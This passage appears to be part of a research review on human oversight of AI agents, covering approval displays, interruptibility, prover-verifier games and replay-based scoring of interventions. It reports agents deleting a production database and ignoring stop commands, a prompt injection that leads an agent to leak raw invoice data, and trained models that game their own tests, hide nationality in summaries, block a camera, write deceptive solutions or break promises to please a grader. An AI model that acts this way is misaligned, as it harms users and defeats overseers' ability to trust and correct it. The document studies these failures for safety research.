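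People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." In the aquarium task, it is reasonable to look up the daily prices, multiply by four visits and compare the total with the annual pass. But the answer can still be wrong if one of the prices is a guess. A summary of the steps draws attention to the method, where the agent did well, and away from the guess. Some people also trusted an answer because it came with evidence, without checking whether the evidence supported it.

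The third study compared the agent's ordinary display with a new one that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links into the full record. Each person judged two right and two wrong answers with each display. When people caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy was about the same, at 77% and 73%. But when people missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

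The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct answers. People rejected two of these with the ordinary display and none with the new one. With so few people, a difference of two answers could easily be chance. If the difference is real, the new display prevented false alarms but no wrong approvals, and left people more confident in the wrong answers they had approved.

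One possible cause is the green ticks beside the requirements. The researchers prepared the display by hand and ticked every requirement that the agent had recorded as met, even if it had not been, so the list repeated the agent's mistakes.

### Showing what an action would complete

Sometimes no single step looks wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, but sending the file would break the user's instruction.

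Their display shows the original instruction word for word, the exact action, and a statement that the attachment contains material from the raw rows. The statement links to the steps that support it. The information comes from separate software that records what the agent does, so it doesn't depend on the agent's own account. The display leaves the reviewer to judge whether the action breaks the rule.

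In an experiment published in November 2026, 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. This produced 960 decisions. For each display, 120 were on unsafe requests and 120 on legitimate ones.

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
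| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instruction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two displays contained the same facts, so the difference between them shows the effect of how those facts were arranged. After statistical adjustment, the consequence display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

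Approvals of legitimate requests fell slightly as the displays became more informative. The drop may be due to chance, but it could matter a great deal where unsafe requests are rare. Suppose that 20 requests in 1,000 are unsafe, as in the first section's example, and that people behave as they did in the experiment. Compared with the short description, the consequence display would prevent about 6 unsafe approvals and cause about 57 more refusals of legitimate requests. It would be worth using only if a wrong approval did more than about nine times as much harm as a wrong refusal, even before counting nearly five extra hours of reading. Reviewers who rarely saw an unsafe request would probably become less suspicious, which would reduce both effects.

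Hossain and colleagues also used the recording software to block actions without asking anyone. With two small language models as agents, this reduced the unsafe actions carried out from 52 to 6 and from 58 to 7, out of 120 attempts each. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. The software missed some violations. The experiment with reviewers didn't include wrong or incomplete statements of the consequence, and a confident but mistaken statement might well lead people to approve the action.

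### When people look, and when they can't

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set rules in advance, worked out plans with the agent, and checked the code afterwards, but they rarely watched the agent at work, possibly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents now work alone for much longer.

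Many of the developers judged the finished work partly by the plan, assuming that the agent had followed it. One said of the steps between plan and result, "I don't care what it does in between." Such a reviewer could easily miss an agent's departure from a good plan. But concentrating on the plan has a practical benefit, because correcting it before work begins avoids having to start again later. One developer found that correcting the agent halfway through didn't work, and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

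According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) concludes that taking part in the planning may not be enough to give people the right amount of trust. Editing a plan, unlike simply approving it, can also turn a good plan into a bad one. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to carry out both the original and the edited plans and compare the results.

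*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 reported incidents in which an interaction between people and an AI system went wrong. In 60 of them, the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop it. Those 60 include 54 of the 242 incidents in which the system was acting with high autonomy, but only 6 of the other 453. Like Perez's collection of AI harms, this collection leaves out correct actions that people stopped.

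In one incident, a coding agent took about nine seconds to delete a company's production database and all its backups. Reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment typically needed 16 seconds to judge even the shortest description, so a preamble would have been useless here. Only a message that made the agent wait could have helped. The developer would also have needed to know that the agent's access token, issued for managing web addresses, could delete databases. Approving a plan that described only the agent's routine task would not have revealed this.

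Trying to stop an agent that has already started can fail too. A researcher at Meta watched an agent delete messages from her inbox and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it kept going. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. In another case, an agent deleted a database even though its user had ordered a freeze on all changes. Because an agent can act against its instructions, limits on what it can access and backups it can't delete are still necessary, however well it announces its plans.

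### What an agent should announce

An agent should probably ask about a few important choices, before the work begins if possible. In the branches example, it could say that it found 14 branches, 5 of them are on the shared server, and 2 of those contain work saved nowhere else. It could add that it assumed "old" means unchanged for three months. The developer can judge all of this against what she wanted, and she doesn't need to approve the command that lists the branches.

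The case for asking for approval rarely is fairly strong. The paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, and many Claude Code users have switched the prompts off. Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, also argue for explaining planned steps before an agent carries them out, and warn that showing too many steps can discourage people from checking them. Their paper is a position paper and includes no experiment.

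There is less evidence that plans and assumptions are the right things to announce. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, but not that they reject the right ones. Participants in the Microsoft studies liked seeing the agent's assumptions, and some used them to find errors, but the display that included the assumptions didn't reduce the number of errors people missed. Participants also saw the assumptions only after the agent had finished, when a correction would have meant redoing some of the work.

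Some assumptions also arise only once work has begun, as when the web agent couldn't find the youth price. OpenAI advises developers to let the model make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and continue, but to have it stop before doing anything destructive or irreversible. It also describes how an agent can ask a question and keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer. This is a sensible way to save the supervisor's time, provided the agent can tell which actions it can reverse. The agent that deleted the database and its backups would have needed to recognise that its command was irreversible.

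No experiment described here has compared asking supervisors a few questions about the plan with prompting them for every command, on the same tasks, counting both false alarms and wrong approvals. Such a comparison would need to include plans that look reasonable but are wrong, especially if developers train agents on whether people approve, because that training can reward an agent for making bad plans look better as well as for making better plans.

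## Training models to give reasons that people can check

When developers train an agent on whether people approve of its work, an override counts against whatever the agent was doing, even if the action was right. Suppose a robot can choose a familiar action worth 0.6 or an odd-looking one worth 1. Its supervisor stops the odd action with probability $p$, and a stopped action earns nothing. The odd action then earns $1 - p$ on average, so the robot learns to avoid it if she stops it more than 40% of the time. If the developers also subtract 1 for every override, the average falls to $1 - 2p$, and the robot learns to avoid the odd action if she stops it more than 20% of the time. The odd action is still the better one, but this training doesn't distinguish between alarming the supervisor and doing the task badly.

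### Ignoring overrides, or taking them as hints

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) give a similar example in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. A warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6, or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Trips outside earn only about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider carrying boxes in more important.

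Orseau and Armstrong call a robot *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't stop it from eventually learning to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Some methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn more reward, already have this property, including Q-learning. Suppose a robot that goes outside earns a reward of 1 for carrying a box, but half the time someone shuts it down first and it earns nothing. Q-learning updates the robot's estimate of going outside using the best action available there, which is carrying a box, even if someone then shut it down. Ignoring any discount for delay, the robot learns that going outside is worth 1. A similar method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually came next. Half the time that was a forced shutdown, so the estimate settles near 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple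 change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

To learn what an action is worth, the robot sometimes has to complete it when people would normally interrupt. In the proof, the stop button therefore fails at random, less and less often as training goes on. These failures may be acceptable for a robot in the rain, but not for a car.

A safely interruptible robot also learns nothing from justified overrides. Orseau and Armstrong assume the designers have already specified the right reward. But if the reward leaves out rain damage to the robot, the shutdowns may be the best available evidence of what is missing.

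*Q-OIL* (2026) trains robots whose operators sometimes take over, treating the operator's action as a hint about what to try, without assuming it was the best one. Across about 40,000 steps of human intervention, the fully trained robot preferred different actions, with estimated values at least as high as those of the operators' actions. This comparison favours the robot, because training selects the actions with the highest estimated values. A more informative result is that people's interventions were also worse than their own demonstrations of the task. One likely reason is that an operator who takes over can't see the robot's whole strategy and may switch to another, such as grasping the object from a different side.

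Operators also differ in skill. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) compared two operators, who needed 99 and 125 steps on average to finish a pushing task. After an hour of training, a method that copied their corrections succeeded 63% of the time on average, but the lower end of the confidence range was 40%. The paper's own method, which also learns from the results of the task, depended less on the operator's skill. These figures are rough because there was only one training run per operator.

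These methods limit the damage that a mistaken override does to training, but they don't help the supervisor make fewer mistakes. To reduce those mistakes, developers could train the system to present its work so that a less capable supervisor can tell whether the work is right.

### A small model that checks a large one

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried training models to give reasons that people can check, using grade-school maths problems, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They use "legibility" to mean how easily someone can check a solution. In robotics the word refers to revealing a goal, so "checkable" is clearer here.

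In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get the right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

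The researchers then set up a game between two models. A large *prover* writes solutions, and a small *verifier* scores how likely each one is to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The prover is instructed to play either a helpful role, in which it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, or a sneaky role, in which it earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

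In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. In a later round, the sneaky prover's solution had only one wrong step. It multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, making Shawna 15, and then correctly multiplied 15 by five to get 75.

Each round of training has three steps:

1. The researchers train a new verifier on right and wrong solutions from the original prover and all earlier rounds.
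2. They train the prover in both roles against this verifier, starting again from the original prover.
3. They add the new solutions, including the successful deceptions, to the next verifier's training data.

The ideal verifier accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejects every wrong solution that any similar prover could write.

In practice the reward is less tidy. Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. The helpful prover's reward is

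$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if the solution is correct and } V' > 0 \\ -V' & \text{if it is wrong and } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A correct solution that the verifier finds less convincing than average therefore earns −1, while a wrong but slightly convincing one might earn only −0.2. Penalising the correct solution in this way is much like penalising a right action because it looked odd. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. They suspect the prover's two roles soon developed different styles, so the verifier could recognise the sneaky prover without finding its errors.

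With the first reward, the sneaky prover needed more and more training in each round to fool the verifier. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to check, perhaps because the prover could predict the verifier's mistakes too easily.

To test whether people benefited too, the researchers collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Everyone saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. By the end of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. They also became quicker over the rounds. Nobody had trained the prover on human judgements, so the changes that made solutions easier for a small model to check also made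 them easier for people to check.

The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained purely for right answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained purely for right answers.

There is less evidence about how well people resist deliberate deception. In a pilot study with ten people, participants became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the results, because participants saw the rounds in order over about a month.

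The method also needs problems with known answers, and a solution that people can check may not describe how the model reached its answer. This hardly matters in maths, because anyone can confirm that 5 × 9 is 45. But the operator of Tong's warehouse robot can't confirm from the floor that a shelf bracket is giving way, however clearly the robot explains it.

### Newer models, and a step towards actions

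Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only for correctness, then left it unchanged while they trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. In a test on 1,024 problems, accuracy was 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after. Their version of the original game reached only 22.3%, though they note that its prover had no room to reason before writing, which may explain part of the gap. The models were small and several years old, and no people judged the translations.

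The arrangement resembles an agent that acts first and explains afterwards, so how the translator handles a wrong solution matters. Kim and Lee penalise the translator for making a wrong answer convincing, but penalise it more for any translation that scores below average. With their reported settings, the first penalty can't exceed about 1.7 and the second is always 2, so the translator still does better by making a wrong answer at least slightly more convincing than its other attempts.

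*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tested more recent models on 198 difficult science questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the right answer to each question but was instructed to argue for a wrong one. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could question it for up to 12 rounds. Sonnet persuaded Haiku to accept the wrong answer in 12 runs (6.1%), and in 18 runs (9.1%) when Sonnet was also told that Haiku was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. This difference could be due to chance.

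These rates are fairly low for a verifier with no special training. However, Sonnet had no practice at fooling this verifier, whereas the sneaky prover had thousands of training steps. The figures also don't measure how often Haiku would reject an honest argument. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a model working near the limit of its ability may reject sound arguments as well as accept flawed ones.

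*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) brings the idea closer to actions by having one model search for evidence and another answer from it. The method adds noise to the evidence to create misleading cases, instead of training a sneaky searcher. This takes fewer resources, but the noise isn't targeted at the second model's weaknesses, as a trained adversary's evidence would be. Searching is also a low-risk action, since a bad search can usually be repeated, whereas deleting a database may be permanent.

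### Rewarding a forecast instead of the result

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied agents that take several steps at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for the rewards that come later, so an agent can learn a sequence of steps that scores well for reasons nobody understands. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes that credit. An overseer forecasts how useful each step will be, and the agent earns only

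$$\text{reward for step } i = r_i + A_i$$

where $r_i$ is the immediate reward and $A_i$ is the forecast. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look promising to the overseer. A later override can't reduce the reward for an earlier step either, because it is one of the later results that MONA ignores.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three small environments:

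- **Programming.** A model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that poor code could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but better on a separate set of good ones. This was the pattern over ten training runs with each method.
- **Loan decisions.** A model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of the summary. With MONA, it did about as well as possible without using nationality.
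- **A camera and two boxes.** A simulated agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera with one box so that it could push both in. With MONA, it pushed in one box and finished.

The loan example should worry anyone who relies on an agent's written summaries. Given Welsh and English applicants who were otherwise identical, the model described the same finances more sceptically for the English one. A second model checked the summaries and penalised any mention of nationality, but the average penalty was below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but its summaries still left it out.

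The forecast must not depend on what happens later. When Farquhar and colleagues based the forecast on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and the hidden use of nationality returned.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent doesn't learn good steps that the overseer fails to recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would be hard, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. Suppose a familiar move will eventually be worth 6 and an odd move 10, but the overseer forecasts 6 for the familiar move and only 2 for the odd one. MONA trains the agent to play the familiar move. If the agent can explain the odd move first and the overseer raises her forecast to 9, the agent can learn to play the odd move.

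Farquhar and colleagues allow such explanations, but warn that they make it easier for the agent to earn reward for a single bad step. A move worth −10 would also earn 9 if the agent could explain it equally well. More careful forecasts would help, and since an overseer needs them only during training, they could come from a research team or a prediction market. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and proposed it for future systems that could exploit mistakes their overseers can't detect.

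### Learning to persuade

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. They collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and reward the first model for outputs with high predicted ratings. If people sometimes give high ratings to convincing errors, the training may reward those errors too.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long passages and programming problems. For the passages, 35 people had three minutes to judge an answer and the model's argument for it. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The table gives results before and after training, and its figures for false approvals cover only problems that the model got wrong both times.

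| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general ratings of chatbots | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. On the passages, the trained models invented statistics, quoted selectively and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programs, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tended to use.

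This evidence is now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. The human judgements may still show that people approve many wrong answers from models like these, but they are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such models. Rewarding a model for approval still creates a clear incentive to mislead when people can't detect its errors, but it is much less certain how often models learn to do so in normal training.

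Kirchner and colleagues saw a similar result when they dropped the two roles and rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier. The prover eventually learned to exploit the verifier's weaknesses, and the researchers ended each round when fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. Retraining the verifier on these failures usually made it harder to exploit, but people's judgements did not improve significantly in a pilot study.

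A model can also learn to reason about what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers used documents because a model might recognise a direct statement in its instructions as a test.

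Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. In a late version of o3, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. In an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Højmark and colleagues also tested how beliefs about the grader affected coding style in two versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. On average, these beliefs shifted the original's choices by 33 points and the choices of a version trained to cheat on tests by 86 points.

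Released models also go through safety training, so these results may not apply to them. But the results show a problem with training a model to give honest reasons. If the grader rewards honesty, a model that values honesty and one that aims only for the grader's approval will behave in the same way. They may behave differently later, when the second model thinks that a supervisor mainly wants the job finished. The 9% figure is mildly encouraging, because the late version usually kept its promise when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. Truthfulness here depended largely on what the model thought its grader wanted, whereas in the file-deletion game messages were truthful by assumption.

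### Rewarding the supervisor's decision

Developers could reward an agent when its announcement leads the supervisor to the correct decision, whether that is to approve the action or to stop it. In the first section's invented example, the more persuasive announcement won more approvals but was worse than no announcement at all. An agent rewarded for each approval would still learn to use that announcement, while an agent penalized for the supervisor's mistakes would learn to use the less persuasive one.

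None of the training experiments described above used this reward in full. Kirchner and colleagues came closest, because their helpful prover lost more reward the more convincing its errors were. But the prover also lost a point when the verifier correctly rejected a wrong solution, whereas this proposal would count a message that exposed the agent's own mistake as a success.

An agent rewarded only for the supervisor's decisions could get a perfect score by never doing anything surprising, so it would need a separate reward for the task. Kim and Lee's division of labour, in which one model chooses the action and another explains it, might help. The explaining model would be rewarded only for the supervisor's decision.

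The results from MONA point to a harder problem. Developers usually have to look at what happened afterwards to know whether the supervisor decided correctly. If those outcomes affect the reward, the agent has a reason to influence them, or at least the evidence that developers see, much as the simulated agent blocked the camera. Developers would need evidence that the agent can't alter.

### Deceptive examples and outside evidence

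Of these safeguards, training with deliberately misleading examples has the best experimental support, but most of the evidence comes from maths problems with known answers. The misleading examples trained the verifier, while the people in the main study saw only honest attempts, some of them wrong. Human supervisors might also benefit from practising on misleading examples. For a coding agent, developers could write plans that seem careful but contain one bad assumption, such as treating a shared branch as private, and mix them with good plans that look strange. If every strange plan in the practice set were bad, supervisors would only learn to reject strange plans.

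Developers can also make an agent's claims easier to check against evidence that the agent did not produce. In Wen and colleagues' study, people could see the whole passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words. Few people can read that in three minutes, let alone check an argument against it. A link to the exact sentence quoted would make an invented quotation easier to spot, but not a quotation that leaves out an important qualification nearby.

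Researchers have tested parts of this approach by changing what reviewers see, without training the agents to make better claims. Chen and colleagues found that labelling the evidence reduced false alarms among their reviewing models. Hossain and colleagues showed reviewers facts about a risky request taken from independent records of what the agent had done.

Training could use evidence that software can check. If a coding agent says that two branches contain work saved nowhere else, software can compare the branches and penalise a false statement, however persuasive it is. Even a model that pursues only a high score would then do better by reporting this accurately. But software can't determine whether the developer would want to keep that work, or whether the agent has left out a third branch that it never examined.

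The supervisor's decision would still matter in those cases, because if she stops the action, developers have to find out what effect it would have had before they can decide whether to reward the agent for its explanation.

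## Replaying a run to learn whether an intervention was needed

Companies that test driverless cars have long had to work out what a car would have done if its safety driver had not taken over. Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, was already simulating this in 2015.

Schwall et al. (2020) describe a later, fuller version of the method in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*. They applied it to 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix in 2019. For each takeover, they gave the driving software the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data, and let it drive on for a few seconds in simulation. They then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded position of another road user.

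An overlap in the simulation doesn't always mean there would have been a crash. Suppose a Waymo car slows for a pedestrian near a crossing, and the safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. The car behind never had to slow down, so when the Waymo car keeps slowing in the simulation, the recorded car drives straight through it. A real driver would probably have braked, so in such cases Schwall and colleagues replaced the recording with a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision.

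In simulation, 29 of the takeovers led to contact and more than 99.9% did not. The cars also had 18 real contacts, including one during 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. The 99.9% figure is not a false-alarm rate, because it covers every time a car left automated mode, and only a tiny fraction of those were for safety reasons. A takeover can also be right without preventing a collision, such as when the car is about to run a red light. And the simulation used a single response for each situation, although a distracted driver might have braked later.

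California used to require companies to report takeovers, including routine and precautionary ones. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dropped this requirement because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" (California DMV, *Final Statement of Reasons*). The new rules, approved in April 2026, focus on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). This probably gives a clearer picture of failures, but the new takeover figures will leave out cases where a test driver needlessly stops a correct manoeuvre, because the driver isn't responding to a system failure.

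### Running the same task again

Software agents can be easier to replay than cars, because developers can sometimes put everything the agent was working on back as it was. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did this in a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and send emails. To score an intervention, their software does the following:

1. It restores the state just before the chosen action by repeating every earlier action and checking that each result is identical.
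2. It carries out the supervisor's replacement action instead of the agent's own.
3. It lets the same agent carry on alone to the end of the task, five times.
4. It does the same with the agent's original action, also five times.

If $a_t$ is the agent's action at step $t$, $a'$ is the replacement, and $Y_j$ is 1 when continuation $j$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, the score is

$$\hat{\rho}(t, a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t)$$

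The second term is there because agents often recover without help. When Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's own action from a random step of a failed run, the agent succeeded 28% of the time. Crediting the supervisor with those successes would make it look much more useful than it was.

In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and email him about the compensation. The refunds were right, but the email was incomplete, so the run failed. Canale and Soulis showed the failed run to 13 models and asked each to correct it with a single action. Seven models rewrote the email in ways that led to success in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the original email. Each of these seven models therefore scored $5/5 - 1/5$, or 80 percentage points.

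Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed the last refund from the correct €2.66 to €12.26. The agent succeeded in three of five replays with its original refund and in none of five with Gemini's, so the score was −60 points. The task included an annual cap on compensation, which may be why the correct refund was so small.

### Supervising while the agent works

Canale and Soulis also tested five models as live supervisors on 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. Before each action that the agent couldn't undo, the supervisor saw the run so far and either let the action go ahead or replaced it. It could intervene only once per run, and it lost 5 points if it did.

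| Supervisor | Failing runs interrupted | Gain in success on failing runs | Succeeding runs interrupted | Net score per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 18.1 |

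The supervisors interrupted nearly every failing run, but their interventions raised the success rate by less than half. They were much better at recognizing when a run needed help than at choosing an action that would make it succeed.

The false-alarm rates range from 4% to 32%, but they include only interventions in runs that were going to succeed. A supervisor might also stop a correct refund in a run that would later fail because of an email. That is a false alarm too, but the table counts it as an interruption of a failing run.

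Four of the five models also diagnosed the same 62 failures afterwards, knowing that each run had failed. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised success by 45.2 points in this setting, compared with 30.6 when it supervised live. The other three models showed no clear difference. Sol tended to step in early, and 81% of its live interventions on failing runs made the agent read something, such as a policy document, but did not correct the pending action. The agent still had to make the later decision alone and could repeat its mistake. A company choosing a supervisor should therefore test it live, since a model that is good at diagnosing past failures may be less good at preventing them during a run.

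Failing runs made up 71% of this test, far more than most companies would tolerate. Suppose only 5% of runs would fail, and that interrupting a successful run loses the 5 points but does no other harm. At the rates in the table, Gemini 3.8 Flash would still gain about 1.7 points per run, while GPT-6 Luna would lose about 0.1. Luna would interrupt about six successful runs for every failing one.

### Why the false alarms were harmless

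Interrupting a succeeding run did almost no harm in this test. Averaged over the 25 runs, the effect on success was between 0 and +0.8 points, where 0.8 points is a net difference of one successful continuation. Usually the supervisor had replaced the agent's refund or email with one of its own, and the agent saw the result and still finished the task. Canale and Soulis had also kept only successes that the agent could repeat at least four times out of five, so these runs were hard to disrupt.

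This may not apply where an agent can't resume after an interruption. The Tupolev's crew at Überlingen had about half a minute to follow the order to climb, and a correct instruction after that was no use to them. Some supervisors also shut the system down instead of replacing one action and letting it continue, so the rest of the work is lost. At Nagoya, the override moved the aircraft into a dangerous state. A fixed penalty of 5 points would be far too low in any of these cases.

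*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence that agents' errors cluster in time, so scoring a single replaced action may also understate the value of staying involved.

Replay needs a system that developers can restore exactly. Canale and Soulis think their method would work with databases and virtual machines, but they have tested it only in their simulated shop, with small models as the agents. If it does work, a company could run a stopped action in a copy of its system and tell the supervisor what it would have done, which she normally can't find out after an override.

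### Limiting needless interventions in advance

Replay measures false alarms after they happen, but a developer might also want some assurance beforehand that they will be rare. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical limit on false alarms from automated supervisors. Its software uses past runs that nobody interrupted to learn a combination of warning signs, such as an agent repeating a command that has already failed. At each step $s$ of a new run, the warning is either on ($X_s = 1$) or off ($X_s = 0$).

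Successful runs can set off the warning too, so the software doesn't intervene the first time. It behaves like a gambler who starts with 1 and bets at every step that the warning will be on. After $t$ steps the gambler has

$$E_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \frac{e^{\lambda X_s}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\lambda}}$$

Here $p$ is how often the warning may be on in a run that doesn't need help, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bets. If the chance of a warning is never above $p$, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the probability that $E_t$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The software therefore intervenes when it does. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the gambler has to turn 1 into 100 before the software intervenes.

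In the paper's experiment, $p$ was 0.78 and $\lambda$ about 0.33. Each step multiplied the total by about 1.07 if the warning was on and by about 0.77 if it was off. Even with the warning on at every step, the total would take 73 steps to reach 100. The method may suit a coding agent that wanders for hundreds of steps, but it could not have stopped the agent that deleted a production database in about nine seconds.

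The full guarantee adds a second term to $\alpha$, because the software has to learn the warning signs and $p$ from a limited number of runs. If that term is 2%, setting $\alpha$ to 1% limits needless interventions to 3% of the runs that don't need one, and setting it to 5% limits them to 7%. But with a smaller $\alpha$, the software misses more failures. The guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the old ones, which may stop being true if the agent is updated. It also assumes that leaving out one training run would rarely change the learned warning much.

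*Learn then Bet* tested the method on a small coding model, using 180 runs for training and 120 for evaluation. It stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed (30%) and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded (14%). The 14% is consistent with the guarantee because only 34 of the training runs succeeded. With so few, the paper's simplified formula gives a limit of about 37% at best, at 95% confidence, though its exact formula can give a tighter one. A company would need many more successful runs to get a usefully low limit.

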